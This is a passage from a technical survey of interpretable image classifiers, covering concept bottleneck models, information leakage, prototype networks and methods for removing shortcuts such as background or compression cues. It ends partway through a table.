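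Only one of these studies tested directly for shortcuts, and it found little difference between a bottleneck and its backbone. Srivastava and colleagues tested VLG-CBM on Waterbirds, where birds are pasted onto different backgrounds. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on ordinary bird photographs to 69.8%, and VLG-CBM's, with an NEC of 5, fell from 75.8% to 69.8%. They present this as a sign that the bottleneck generalises as well as the original model. The result also implies that limiting each species to about five named concepts did almost nothing to reduce the harm from unfamiliar backgrounds.

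## Concepts labelled by a vision-language model

Bottlenecks that learn their concepts from CLIP or an object detector can inherit mistakes from that pretrained network as well as from their backbone. Debole and colleagues measured how well such labelling models agree with people and how good the resulting concept scores are.

They compared five bottlenecks:

| Model | Source of the concept labels |
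|---|---|
| Human-labelled CBM | People |
| LLaVA-labelled CBM | LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images |
| LaBo | CLIP's similarity scores, which serve directly as concept scores |
| LF-CBM (label-free) | CLIP's similarity scores, which a concept layer learns to reproduce |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects matching a phrase |

The models classified whether the object in computer-generated Shapes3d scenes was a red pill, using 42 concepts. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they predicted gender from 39 concepts, such as "wearing lipstick". For the CUB bird photographs, they used 112 concepts. All five models used the same concept list for each dataset, so odd concepts like "loud music" could not affect the comparison. The short list lowered accuracy on birds, since the original versions of the three published designs used between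 370 and more than 2,000 concepts.

### Agreement with human labels

Precision is the share of a labeller's positive labels that match people's, and recall is the share of people's positive labels that the labeller finds.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d precision | Shapes3d recall | CelebA precision | CelebA recall | Birds precision | Birds recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
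| Grounding DINO | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

Every Shapes3d image has one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape, so exactly 5 of the 42 concepts are present and random labels would have a precision of about 0.12. LLaVA's labels were hardly more precise. CLIP's figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used human labels from the test set to decide how similar an image and a phrase had to be for the concept to count as present.

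These models can presumably recognise a red wall in a photograph. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes were too unlike the images the models were trained on. They also note that larger labelling models might do better, but that designers of bottlenecks rarely use them because of the computing power required.

Grounding DINO's agreement with human labels on birds looks close to perfect, but in the common 112-concept version of CUB, which Koh and colleagues prepared, a majority vote gives every image of a species the same labels. A bird from a species labelled as grey-legged counts as having grey legs even when a branch hides them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these labels match the original image-by-image labels for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that labelled only what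 is visible in each image should therefore disagree with them fairly often.

High agreement is much easier to reach when the labeller is given the species. VLG-CBM's published labelling method relies on the species, as the "bird pizza" concepts showed, and Debole and colleagues gave LLaVA each image's class before asking whether a concept was present. Some of the agreement on birds may therefore come from being given the species, which a labeller would not have for a new image.

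### Good predictions from poor concept scores

The next table compares the accuracy of the final predictions, measured by F1, with the quality of the concept scores. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Model | Shapes3d label F1 | Shapes3d concept score | CelebA label F1 | CelebA concept score | Birds label F1 | Birds concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
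| LLaVA-labelled CBM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The concept score is hard to interpret. Debole and colleagues describe it as the area under the ROC curve (the AUC used in the pneumonia study), averaged over all concepts. Guessing gives 0.5 on that measure. A value of 0.31 would mean that the models usually scored images *without* the concept higher than images with it, and reversing every score would raise the value to 0.69. It is hard to see why so many models would get their concepts backwards, and Debole and colleagues don't explain it.

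The numbers would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, though this is only a guess about what the code computed. Random guessing would then score as high as the concept is common, which averages about 0.12 on Shapes3d, so 0.31 would be poor but better than chance. The scores are safer to use for comparing models on the same dataset than as absolute measures of quality.

Even read that way, they support the finding from the random-word tests that good predictions do not require good concepts. LF-CBM nearly matched the human-labelled CBM at finding red pills, although its concept scores were far worse, and it did better at predicting gender. The models also differed in their backbones on these two datasets, where LF-CBM used CLIP and the human-labelled CBM used a ResNet-18. A stronger backbone could explain LF-CBM's accurate predictions, but it would not make the names of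 its concepts more reliable.

The concept scores also show what the bottlenecks inherited from their labellers. CLIP's own labels scored 0.30, 0.38 and 0.25 on the three datasets, and the two models that relied on them scored almost the same. VLG-CBM did worse than its labeller on all three datasets. On birds, it scored 0.79 and its labeller scored 0.98.

To see what the scores encoded, the researchers trained random forests to predict each human concept from all of a model's scores, and recorded which scores the forests relied on. LF-CBM's "green object" score also helped to predict green and lime floors and walls, so it seemed to indicate that something in the picture was green. The same data give a disentanglement score, which is 1 if each concept score helps to predict only one human concept. On Shapes3d, it was 0.99 for the human-labelled CBM and 0.28 for LF-CBM.

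### Measuring leakage

A "green object" score that also reveals the colour of the floor has leaked. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) gives two formal definitions in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B:

task leakage: I(score for concept i; label) > I(true concept i; label)

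inter-concept leakage: I(score for concept i; true concept j) > I(true concept i; true concept j)

These quantities are difficult to estimate for continuous scores. Debole and colleagues therefore use a more practical measure, called LEAK:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first ℓ concepts, and another to predict it from the model's scores for the same concepts.
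3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 from the second's. A positive gap means that the scores are more useful than the concepts they stand for.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, the number of concepts, and combine the gaps:

LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap at ℓ, 0)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers that use true values. Dividing by Z makes the largest possible value 1.

Here is an invented example with three concepts, where the task is to predict gender.

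| Concepts used | F1 with true values | F1 with model's scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blurry" | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| "Blurry", "smiling" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "Blurry", "smiling", "wearing lipstick" | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05, counted as 0 |

The positive gaps add up to 0.50, and Z is 1 − 2.00/3 = 0.33. LEAK is therefore 0.50 / (3 × 0.33) = 0.5. Most of it comes from "blurry", which should carry almost no information about gender.

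The measured values were as follows.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled CBM | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA-labelled CBM | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| LF-CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The human-labelled CBM leaked on every dataset, and on CelebA it leaked about as much as LaBo. Its leakage was concentrated in a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald", while LaBo's was spread thinly across all its concepts.

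The prompt may partly explain the LLaVA-labelled model's 0.99 on CelebA. It gave the person's gender before asking about a moustache or lipstick, so LLaVA could have based its answers on gender and made little use of the face. A bottleneck trained on those answers would learn to encode gender in many of its scores. This remains a guess, because nobody reran the experiment without the gender in the prompt.

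Low values of LEAK are less informative than high ones. A model that predicts the label badly can hardly do better than predictions made from the true concepts, which probably explains VLG-CBM's 0.06 on Shapes3d. On the bird data, if the true concept labels are the usual species-level ones, each species has its own pattern of 112 labels, and a linear classifier could in principle identify every bird's species from it. No model could then do much better, however much its scores leak.

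In simulations, noisy copies of the true concepts had a LEAK of 0.001, while scores made of the label plus a little noise had a LEAK of 0.96. Blending the true concepts with one another gave about 0.6, although this added no new information. A high LEAK can therefore mean that a model has blended its concepts, used information from outside the list, or both.

### Why human labels do not prevent leakage

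Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows from how these models are trained. Training optimises each score to predict its concept but does not penalise any other information it encodes. A single score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective.

Suppose a model gives "bald" a score of 2 for bald men, −2 for men with hair and −6 for women with hair, and treats positive scores as "bald", which is correct for all three groups. A head that checks whether the score is below −4 can still use it to separate the women from the men.

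A model can learn such scores without seeing the final label. The human-labelled CBM in the comparison learned its concepts before its final layer. Most bald people are men, so looking male is useful evidence for "bald", and a model trained on perfect human labels would only learn this correlation more accurately.

The same example shows how leakage can undermine a correction. Users of an ordinary bottleneck typically mark a concept as absent by setting its score to the 5th percentile of the values seen in the data. If the model mistakes a man with short hair for a bald man, the user might set "bald" to about −6. That corrects the score but also gives the head evidence that he is a woman.

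Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. Men and women with hair would then get roughly the same "bald" score. The researchers also add random noise during training, which makes small remaining differences harder to use.

To test this, they left some attributes out of the concept list and measured how much the scores still reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The table gives this reduction as a percentage of the original uncertainty.

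| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary CBM | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary CBM | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The Shapes3D result is the clearest demonstration of leakage in these studies. The task was to name an object's shape, but the listed concepts covered only its colour and size, which give very little information about shape. The ordinary bottleneck was still always right. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes, which is what a model without leakage should achieve with these concepts. The penalty worked much less well on CIFAR-10's small photographs, where almost all of the hidden information remained.

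Bird classifiers may also leak because human labels alone predict species poorly. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original image-by-image human labels and reached a species accuracy of only 37.5%, whereas many published bottlenecks exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the labels are noisy and an image model may detect shades of difference that a yes-or-no label omits, but the large gap still needs explaining.

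Much of that gap seems to come from features that cover most of the image. When the researchers replaced a ResNet-50 with a network that computes each feature from a small patch, their accuracy in predicting species from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, scores for the body, wings and tail often responded to the bird's head. Species-level labels make this more likely, because a model that recognises the species can predict all of that species' usual concepts, whether or not they are visible.

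Debole and colleagues' human-labelled bird model made this especially easy. Its ResNet-18 had been pretrained on the same species and produced 200 outputs, one for each species. The next layer computed concepts such as "brown wing" from those outputs. The model's high concept score of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that it used the wings in the image.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be useful because concept lists are usually incomplete. If a list of animal features omits "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to also predict well when a user supplies all the true concept values. Leakage would count as benign if the model remained accurate and responsive to corrections.

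This is a good argument about accuracy, and the Shapes3D result supports it, since removing the leakage made the classifier almost useless. It is less convincing about explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But without leakage, "bald" would at least mean bald, and developers could tell from the model's poor accuracy that something was missing from the list.

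The paper also sets aside the concern that leakage lets a model exploit shortcuts, on the grounds that shortcuts are a general problem of neural networks. That is a fair defence of concept models when they are compared with ordinary networks. But it offers little help to someone who chose a concept model to see the shortcuts, because leaked information appears in the explanation under another concept's name.

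### Stronger labelling models

LLaVA-Phi3 and CLIP are weak labellers by the standards of 2026. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces LangCBM, which fine-tunes a large vision-language model to describe an image's concepts in text. A small system then extracts the concepts and predicts the label. The paper reports accurate concept predictions in tests that include synthetic images, the kind on which the older labellers did worst.

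Better labels should reduce the errors that a bottleneck inherits from its labeller. The human-labelled CBM suggests the limit of this improvement, because its training labels matched human judgement by definition. It had the best concept scores on all three datasets but still showed leakage.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses a text caption as the bottleneck. A large multimodal model writes a caption for each image, and a classifier predicts the label from the caption alone. The paper describes this design as free of leakage by construction. The classifier receives only words, with no numerical scores in which a network could hide extra information.

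The captions can still be misleading. A captioning model that recognises a species might mention its typical grey legs even when a branch hides them, just as the species-level labels do. In the marker example, a caption might mention the metal letter beside the patient, and the classifier could learn to rely on it. A reader might then at least notice the shortcut, which was hidden in the opaque model.

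## Birds classified with car prototypes

Prototype networks explain their predictions with pictures instead of named concepts, showing parts of a new image beside the patches of training photographs that the network scores as similar. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the bird patches in bird classifiers of this kind with patches from photographs of cars. The most accurate altered model still identified the right species 85.7% of the time.

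### How a prototype network classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. Rudin is one of its authors. The bird version works as follows:

1. A pretrained image network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The model stores 2,000 prototype vectors, ten for each of 200 species. It compares each prototype with all 49 vectors and keeps the closest match.
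3. A linear layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

If d is the distance between a prototype and the closest vector in the image, then

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when d is zero. Leaving out ε, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. In one of the paper's examples, a red-bellied woodpecker's head has a similarity of 6.5 to a stored head, and its wing has a similarity of 4.4 to a stored wing. Both count towards the correct species.

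The backbone and the prototypes first train together. Training pulls some part of each image towards a prototype of its own species and pushes all parts away from the prototypes of other species. At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers. Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as part of a real image. The linear layer is then refitted. Chen and colleagues prove that projection does not change a confident, correct prediction if the prototypes move only a short distance.

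The accuracy cost was small. Across six backbones, ProtoPNet scored between 3.5 points below and 2.9 points above the same network without prototypes.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProtoViT, which applies prototype-based classification to vision transformers. Each prototype consists of up to four neighbouring patches, and the model adds up their cosine similarities, so a match scores between −4 and 4. Before the comparison, ProtoViT subtracts the image's summary vector from every patch vector, and accuracy drops substantially without this step. Every comparison therefore depends on the whole image, although the user sees only a few patches.

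"This looks like that" is an appealing form of explanation because people use it too. Radiologists, for example, compare a suspected tumour with typical ones. Rudin counts such models as interpretable because the similarities are also part of their own calculations. But as Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) point out in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, the explanation relies on the unstated premise that two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a person. Otherwise, a reader would have to understand the backbone's vectors to know why the network matched them.

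### Replacing the bird patches

Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT on birds in the usual way. For each stored prototype, they then searched a collection of car photographs for the patches with the most similar vectors, stored those instead, and refitted the last layer. They did the same with photographs of 13 bird species outside the 200 in the task. The table gives accuracy on the original bird test set.

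| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With CaiT, the cars cost 1.5 points. The smallest model, DeiT-Tiny, lost 6.7.

The altered models' explanations are strange but arithmetically correct. In one, the main evidence that a bird is a Least Auklet is that its eye resembles a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The model computes this score and uses it in its prediction so, in the terms used for concept bottlenecks, the link from scores to prediction is intact and the problem is in the link from image to score.

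If a prototype showing a headlight works nearly as well as one showing part of a bird, then we can't tell from the bird prototype which property the model is using. It could be a round shape, or a bright spot on a dark background. Sometimes the property is a useful one. The altered model matched the blue parts of a Lazuli Bunting with blue parts of cars, and blue is a good clue to that species. The original model might use a picture of a blue wing for its color, but a reader would probably take it as evidence about wings.

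The swap resembles the tests of concept bottlenecks with random words, but it used the car vectors closest to the original prototypes instead of random ones. A simpler version, which assigned car photographs to bird species at random and relied on the usual projection step, reached only 74.5% with CaiT. So some of the 85.7% probably comes from car parts that the backbone already places near bird parts. Using random vectors as prototypes would help show how much comes from refitting the last layer.

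The experiment provides much less evidence about an unaltered model. Such a model's wing prototypes may match wings in new photographs nearly every time, and Chen and colleagues give examples in which the closest patches do show the same part of the bird. The swap doesn't measure how often this happens or test for shortcuts. It does show that high accuracy is poor evidence that the displayed patches are meaningful. Anyone would notice the cars, but patches from other bird species reduced accuracy about as little, and a user who is not a bird expert could easily overlook the mismatch.

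### A shortcut that the prototypes hid

Hoffmann and colleagues had already tested the hidden premise without replacing any prototypes. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files and left the rest unchanged. The compression left marks that people barely notice but that revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to. Something similar could happen by accident if a dataset combined photographs from different sources.

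They trained ProtoPNets on these images and tested them twice, once with the same species compressed and once with no compression.

| Backbone | Same species compressed | No compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the compressed species account for the entire drop. If ResNet-18 began with about 80% accuracy on both halves, its accuracy on the compressed species fell to roughly 9%.

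This experiment is the most direct evidence in this report that a prototype network can hide a shortcut. The explanations showed plausible matches between parts of birds and gave no sign that compression mattered. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression from a test image, the similarity scores fell sharply, although the image looked almost the same. They did not include an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs, so we can't tell whether the prototype layer made the dependence on compression stronger or weaker.

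Randomly compressing training images of all species largely fixed the accuracy problem. ResNet-18 then scored 74.7% on compressed images and 76.3% on uncompressed ones. The similarity scores also became more stable, though not completely. This fix, like the one for CLIP's logo features, required knowing about the shortcut.

The premise can also fail when the network treats two things as similar and people do not. Hoffmann and colleagues changed photographs too slightly for people to see, and a prototype of a bird's head then matched a bird's belly, though the model still predicted the right species.

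### People who accept wrong predictions

Bad matches would matter less if users noticed them. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do, using groups of 50 people recruited online. Participants saw bird photographs and explanations but not species names, so they could not rely on prior knowledge of birds.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right. The study included ProtoPNet, the related model ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps for ordinary networks. The last column below covers only images that the model had classified correctly. Guessing would give 25%.

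| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations helped somewhat, since participants accepted its correct predictions more often than its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the difference was only about three points. In the four-way task, both prototype methods did worse than the heatmaps they were meant to improve on, although the comparison is rough because each method needed its own version of the task. The full ProtoTree explanation was so complicated that participants saw a simplified version and made only the last two decisions.

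Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked, which tests Hoffmann's premise more directly than the other tasks. Both models failed this test. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

The participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. Both figures are well above ProtoPNet's loss in accuracy, but that is a lot of accuracy to give up for explanations that so often failed to expose errors. Bird experts might be better at spotting the errors, since they would know which details separate similar species.

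### Access, projection and named concepts

One reply to the car experiment is that it assumes full access to the model. A hospital that controls its own classifier has little reason to fear that someone will fill it with headlights. This is a good reply if the experiment is about security. It does not affect the point about meaning, because the swap is also a way of testing how much the displayed patches tell us. (Baniecki and Biecek also show that people can deliberately manipulate prototype explanations to hide the real reason for a prediction.)

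Another reply is that this particular swap is impossible on prototype networks that have no projection step, of which PIP-Net is the main example. At each image location, PIP-Net's prototypes compete for a match, and the model keeps the strongest match for each prototype. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) explains, the weights from prototypes to classes cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class. PIP-Net also trains its prototypes to respond alike to two altered versions of an image, which should bring its measure of similarity closer to human judgment.

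Without projection, however, the pictures shown for a prototype are just the training patches that activate it most. Ma and colleagues argue that such pictures cannot explain the model's reasoning, because even the closest patch may be far from the prototype. So projection, the step that allows the swap, also gives a prototype a definite picture. PIP-Net's users often encounter prototypes without a clear meaning, according to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025).

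Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottlenecks for applications where security matters. They expect that a name such as "orange legs" can be checked against the image, and that any shortcuts would at least have names. They are right that names can be checked, since a person can label images for orange legs and measure how often the model agrees. With only a patch showing a leg, that person wouldn't know what to label. But expecting shortcuts to have names of their own is too optimistic, because leaked information appears under the name of some other concept. The link from image to score therefore still needs testing, although names make that easier.

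### Prototypes on frozen backbones

ProtoPNet and ProtoViT retrain their backbones along with their prototypes. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to separate the quality of the prototypes from the effect of adapting the backbone. Newer designs that freeze the backbone make it easier to see what the prototype layer contributes.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) freezes the backbone of a trained classifier and replaces its last layer. It first learns prototypes without labels, by moving each one towards the patch vectors nearest to it. It then trains a linear layer with no negative weights. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, the new classifier was 87.6% accurate on birds, against 88.4% for the original. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was 77.9% accurate, against 80.9%.

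As with concept bottlenecks, more accuracy is lost when explanations have to be short. Keeping only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes for each bird species reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training then raised it to 86.1%.

Janusz and colleagues also tested whether the prototypes stay stable when someone alters other parts of the image. With a DeiT-Small backbone, the strength of the matches changed by only 0.07%, compared with 2.92% for ProtoViT. But the highlighted locations moved about as much as ProtoViT's, scoring 20.3 versus 21.7 on a measure where lower is better. Janusz and colleagues blame the method used to draw the locations. Even if they are right, a user would still see the wrong part of the image highlighted. Stability also doesn't show that a prototype is meaningful, since one that consistently responds to compression marks would be stable too.

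Purity measures how consistently a prototype matches the same part of a bird. ProtoQuant scored 0.47 out of 1. PIP-Net originally scored 0.93, but it used a retrained backbone and a much finer grid. On the same coarse grid as ProtoQuant, it scored 0.34.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, October 2026) presents a more ambitious design. It uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder the same size as the one used by the five-feature bird classifier. DisParQ describes each image with at most 16 visual concepts from a shared set of 1,024, and assigns every location to exactly one of them. It also stores a code for how each concept looks in that image, such as the kind of wheel. A small transformer then reconstructs DINOv2's summary vector from this description, and an ordinary linear classifier makes the prediction.

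| Dataset | Linear probe on DINOv2 | Linear probe on DisParQ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Birds | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| Cars | 93.2% | 91.0% |

These losses are small, but the link from concepts to prediction is harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's. The transformer can combine concepts in complicated ways, so their contributions do not simply add up. Pardyl and colleagues remove one concept at a time and measure how much the predicted class's score drops. In their examples, the four most important concepts accounted for between 56% and 100% of the sum of these drops. Removing concepts tests faithfulness because it changes what the classifier receives, but it tests only the step from concepts to prediction. Removing them one at a time can also miss effects that depend on several concepts together.

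People also found DisParQ's concepts easier to follow than PIP-Net's. In a study with 120 participants, they picked the matching region of a new image from four options 69% of the time with DisParQ and 60% with PIP-Net. This is encouraging evidence that the concepts look consistent to people, but, like the five-feature classifier's maps, it does not show what the encoder responds to within each region.

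DisParQ's high accuracy does not make it safer from shortcuts either. It is trained to reproduce DINOv2's summary vector as closely as possible, including any misleading features. Pardyl and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits its backbone's biases and that concepts that look coherent may still encode spurious correlations. Hoffmann's half-compressed bird photographs would be a good test. Training one linear probe on DINOv2 and another on DisParQ's output would show whether the concept layer passes on the compression marks or filters them out.

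## Removing a shortcut through the concept layer

Concept and prototype layers can hide a shortcut, but they may also help people find and remove one. If a bird classifier lists "beach" and "forest" among its concepts, someone who knows nothing about neural networks can object to those concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) introduces CBDebug, a method that uses such objections to repair the model.

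They tested it on PIP-Net, the prototype network without a projection step, and on a post-hoc concept bottleneck built on CLIP. One task was Waterbirds, where about 95% of the training images show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Another was MetaShift, where the model has to tell cats from dogs and the shortcut is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

The main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group of test images where it does worst. Researchers group the images by label and shortcut, so waterbirds on land form one group. A classifier that relies on backgrounds can have high average accuracy and still score very low on this measure.

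### From an unwanted concept to a retrained model

Six computer science graduate students reviewed the models. They saw the ten training patches that most activated each PIP-Net prototype and the names of the concepts the bottleneck used, and marked anything that seemed irrelevant to the task. Agreement between students for PIP-Net was 98% on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift, but only 51% and 45% for the bottleneck's concepts. GPT-3.5 also reviewed the bottleneck's concepts in a separate experiment.

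CBDebug deletes the marked concepts and then uses them to change the training data:

1. It records how strongly each training image activates the deleted concepts. These scores serve as labels for the shortcut, so nobody has to label the images by hand.
2. It gives more weight to images in which the shortcut and the class disagree, such as a waterbird in a forest.
3. It alters many of the images in which they agree. A waterbird on water might have a picture of bamboo blended into it, while its label stays the same.
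4. It retrains the model on the new data. For PIP-Net this includes the backbone, but for the bottleneck it includes only the final linear layer.

To calculate the weights, CBDebug makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between the labels and the concept scores. A small classifier then estimates the probability η that a given combination of scores and label came from the shuffled copy, and the image's weight is

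weight = η / (1 − η)

With perfect estimates and known backgrounds, this weight would equal the number of images expected if bird and background were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 show land. We would expect 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 images of waterbirds on land. There are only 56, so each should get a weight of 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug calculated from one student's feedback.

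| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights raise the share of waterbirds that are on land from 5% under equal weights to about 39%. The ideal weights would raise it to 74%.

### Worst-group accuracy before and after

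| Model and dataset | Reviewer | Original | Concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | Students | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | Students | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Bottleneck, Waterbirds | Students | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Bottleneck, MetaShift | Students | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
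| Bottleneck, Waterbirds | GPT-3.5 | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| Bottleneck, MetaShift | GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Bottleneck, CelebA | GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |

The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. CBDebug improved worst-group accuracy in every row, while deletion alone improved it only for PIP-Net, and only slightly. On a fourth dataset, of skin lesions, CBDebug raised the AUC from 0.39 to 0.58, where guessing gives 0.50.

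The size of the improvement is uncertain. With student feedback, the bottleneck's result on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points. For the bottleneck, reweighting without altering any images did slightly better than the full method on Waterbirds and CelebA. CBDebug also lowered average accuracy on CelebA, from 76.2% to 68.7%.

The bottleneck's worst-group accuracy was also very low before the repair. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 73.7% on Waterbirds for an ordinary linear probe on a higher-resolution version of the same CLIP model. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their classifiers differently. But the unrepaired probe still did better than the repaired bottleneck, so much of what CBDebug fixed may have come from the bottleneck and not from CLIP.

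### Why deleting a concept can fail

Deletion fails when the remaining scores carry the same information, which is a form of leakage. In an invented example, let "bird" be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let "background" be 1 for water and −1 for land. The model has two concept scores:

"beach" = background

"gull-like body" = 0.4 × bird + 0.6 × background

If someone deletes the concept "beach", the model has to rely on "gull-like body". That score is −0.2 for a waterbird on land and 0.2 for a landbird on water, so a head that classifies images with positive scores as waterbirds gets both wrong. The background still decides every prediction, but the explanation no longer mentions it.

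Keeping "beach" would allow the head to subtract the background:

"gull-like body" − 0.6 × "beach" = 0.4 × bird

This is right for every image. Deleting a shortcut concept can therefore remove the score that the head needs to correct the other scores. But the accurate head would look strange to a reader because it counts a beach as evidence against a waterbird.

Replacement is more obvious in the retrained models. After ordinary retraining, the Waterbirds bottleneck gave high weights to "water" and "bamboo" in place of deleted concepts such as "beach" and "forest". On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". The students had reviewed only the 10 to 30 concepts the bottleneck was using, out of a much longer list. PIP-Net used 100 to 200 prototypes, which may be why it handled deletion better.

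After CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each type of bird all described birds, such as "duck-like body" and "orange wings". This is encouraging, but nobody measured how much background information the scores for these concepts carried. On CelebA, the repaired model's main evidence for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house".

Deleting concepts can also shift predictions toward one class, because concept scores, unlike the terms of the pneumonia model, don't necessarily average to zero. Deleting concepts from the CelebA bottleneck cut its average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below chance, probably because it then assigned most faces to the same class.

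### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues reached a higher worst-group accuracy than CBDebug on two of these benchmarks without using concepts, although their networks also started from a higher level. They trained a network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and the last two datasets are text.

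| Dataset | Shortcut | Original | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
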